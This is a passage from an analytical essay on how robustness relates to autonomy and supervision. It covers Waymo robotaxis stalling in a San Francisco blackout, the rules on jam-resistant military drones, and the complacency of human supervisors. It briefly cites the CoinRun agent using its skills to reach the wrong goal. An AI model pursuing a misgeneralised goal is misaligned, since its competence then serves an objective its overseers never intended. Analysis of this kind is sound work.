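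The Voice of San Francisco reports 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. Just over 800 robotaxis entered the area that day, so each stopped about twice on average. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, each stoppage lasted at least two minutes, and people had to move more than 60 of the cars manually.

The fleet was not robust to hundreds of dark traffic lights, even though each car was fairly robust to one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car normally needs help once an hour and each request takes a worker two minutes. One worker can then look after at most 30 cars. If an outage makes every car ask for help ten times an hour, one worker can look after only three. Testing one car at one dark junction would not reveal this shortage of workers. Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies the internet and society,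 observed that some robotaxis were blocking others. It argued that the jam may be hard to clear if the company treats each car as independent rather than as part of a larger system. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the scale of the disruption was concerning.

Stopping is the standard response when a car leaves its domain or can't decide what to do, and one car stopped at the side of a road does little harm. But in a filing to the state regulator about the outage, San Francisco reported that automated vehicles directly affected the fire department's response in three events, and that emergency dispatchers who called Waymo had long waits. The city added that its records can't give a complete picture. Waymo apologised at a later hearing. According to a summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, the company and the city agreed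 that they rely too much on emergency crews to remove disabled cars. So stopping as a precaution burdened firefighters, and perhaps people waiting for them.

California's new rules address some of this. Since July 2026, companies have had to certify that an emergency official can reach someone who knows the car's situation within 30 seconds, and they must order their cars out of an area within two minutes of an official's message. This lets a fire chief shrink the domain during an emergency, but it depends on staff and communication links, which a large earthquake might overload or cut when the chief most needs them.

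### Rides gained and work lost

Passengers gain most directly from a wider domain. In Waymo's *From the road* (2026), the head of a San Diego foundation for older people calls transport the "lifeline of independence" for them. This is a company announcement and gives no measurements, but someone who can no longer drive probably does benefit from a car that needs no driver.

Taxi and rideshare drivers may lose work for the same reason. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a drivers' union used the outage to press for more accountability while its members worry about their jobs. Hector Castellanos, who drives for Uber and Lyft, wants California to limit self-driving cars to 5% of rideshare vehicles. By late 2025, Waymo was already providing more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County. That number alone isn't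 enough to work out how much income drivers lost, because some passengers would otherwise have driven themselves, taken a bus or stayed at home.

Making the cars safer would not answer Castellanos's objection, because a robotaxi that perfectly handles snow and traffic lights that have lost power can replace a driver on more days of the year. A cap on the number of robotaxis limits autonomy for the sake of fairness, whereas an operational design domain limits it to conditions the cars can handle.

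### Drones that keep flying without a signal

A robotaxi in difficulty can pull over and call for help. In a war, the enemy tries to cut a drone off from help by jamming the radio signals its pilot uses to control it or the satellite signals it uses to find its position. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported in February 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small, remotely piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, partly because of jamming.

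Software that guides a drone through the last part of its flight can keep it on course after it loses its signal. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington estimated in 2025 that this raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need about seven drones per successful attack without the software and between one and two with it. Armies want the technology for this reason, though the figures are wartime estimates.

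A drone described as "resistant to jamming" may be able to navigate without satellites, continue towards a target that a pilot has already chosen, or choose a target itself. Only in the last case does software take over the decision about whom to attack. A drone can also resist jamming while the pilot stays in control. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect, so the pilot can steer the drone or turn it away until impact.

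In most documented uses, military drones do not choose their own targets. Ukraine's security service said that some drones in its June 2025 attack on Russian air bases lost their signal and continued along planned routes to designated targets with the help of AI. The most disputed case comes from Libya, where a United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces had used drones programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. The panel did not establish that any of these drones had killed someone without a human decision.

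An army that needs fewer attempts to hit a target loses fewer drones and exposes fewer of its own soldiers. An army that gives up such weapons may also face an enemy that has them. There is a humanitarian argument for them too. A drone that loses its signal over a town can come down anywhere, so fewer bystanders may die if the software keeps it on a military target the pilot chose.

The main humanitarian objection is that nobody can cancel an attack after the signal is lost. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to cancel if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military one. But without a link, nobody can call off the drone if a school bus pulls up beside the truck or the soldiers start to surrender. The software may also have locked on to the wrong vehicle, in which case resistance to jamming makes it better at reaching the wrong target, just as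 the CoinRun agent's skills helped it reach the wrong goal. Bondar's success rates measure how often drones reach their targets, but don't show whether those targets were the right ones.

Defenders of these weapons reply that nobody can call back an artillery shell either. The comparison is fair for a drone that flies on its own for the last few seconds towards a tank the pilot has just seen. It is much weaker for a drone that searches a district for an hour, because the facts behind the human decision may have changed. The important factors are therefore how long the drone flies after the last human decision, how large an area it covers, and what it may attack.

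The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed limits of this kind in 2021. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. For the rest, it recommends limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the situation, for example only where no civilians are present. These limits are close to an operational design domain for weapons. But an enemy who knows a weapon's limits can push it outside them by disguising a tank or parking it beside a hospital, whereas other road users in San Francisco aren't trying to do this to robotaxis. Armies also can't test against a future enemy the way Waymo can test on the streets where it will drive.

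### What the rules on weapons require

US policy permits autonomous weapons under certain conditions. The 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that they be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, once before development and again before use. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing. If jamming has cut the link to the operator, the weapon can't get that input, so the rule seems to require it to stop.

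The first version of the directive, from 2012, said that a drone that relied on an operator to choose its targets must not choose new ones itself if it lost the connection. This rule allows the drone's flying to be robust to a lost signal, but not its choice of targets, which is much more precise than a general demand for resistance to jamming. The word "appropriate" in the directive is far less precise, and officials can interpret it differently for each weapon.

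No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for further talks on them. A group of government experts in Geneva had a mandate to finish its work on possible rules by the end of 2026, but it decides by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. The EU AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

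### When people supervise less

Besserve and colleagues expected more robust systems to be more autonomous. These cases support the weaker claim that robustness makes it cheaper or easier to operate a system without supervision, but someone usually still has to decide to do so.

Waymo's response to the outage was a choice about supervision as well as an improvement in robustness. The company had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was small. After the outage, it gave the cars more information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", which should mean fewer requests. It could instead have kept the checks and hired more remote workers. More decisive cars may well be the better choice, given what the waiting cars did to traffic.

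In the staffing example, if better software halves the number of requests, the company could either give each worker 60 cars instead of 30, or keep 30 cars per worker and hold half of each worker's time in reserve. The software is equally robust in both cases. But if an unforeseen event again makes every car send ten requests an hour, the workload is 20 times what the staff can handle with 60 cars per worker, and 10 times with 30. Even the larger staff would not be enough, so the company would also need a plan for removing cars from the streets.

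Sometimes supervision weakens without anyone deciding to reduce it. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver at the wheel had been looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board described such distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people pay less attention to a machine that rarely needs correcting. Drivers stay alert when they have to correct a car every few miles, but not when they have to do so once in several thousand miles. A moderate gain in robustness can therefore make the rare failures of a human-supervised system more dangerous, unless the company also changes the supervisor's job.

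Nobody can supervise a drone after jamming cuts its signal, but people have already made the important decisions by then. The designers chose whether it would continue or abandon the attack without a signal, and a commander chose to launch it where jamming was likely. Attributing the loss of control to jamming would obscure both choices.

Regulators can also reduce autonomy without making a system less robust. The DMV did this immediately with its freeway ban, and its rules allow it to require a test driver in the car again.

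Robotaxis affect people who never chose to ride in one, such as construction workers when a car drives into their closed lane, or a patient waiting for a fire crew that a robotaxi has delayed. Some of these bystanders benefit, including pedestrians whom a human driver would have hit. If the crash figures are roughly right, these benefits are probably much larger than the harms from stalled cars. But the benefits and harms go to different people, and a net benefit on average doesn't make up for the income a driver has lost.

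People in these positions have some influence in California, though less than the company and the state. Before starting a service, the company must tell local authorities its domain, but it doesn't need their consent. They also depend on the company for facts. At a regulatory hearing, Waymo at first refused to disclose the number of stoppages, calling it a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded it. Civilians near a front line have no permit hearing and no regulator to ask for the data. After an attack, they may not be able to find out whether a person or a program chose the target.
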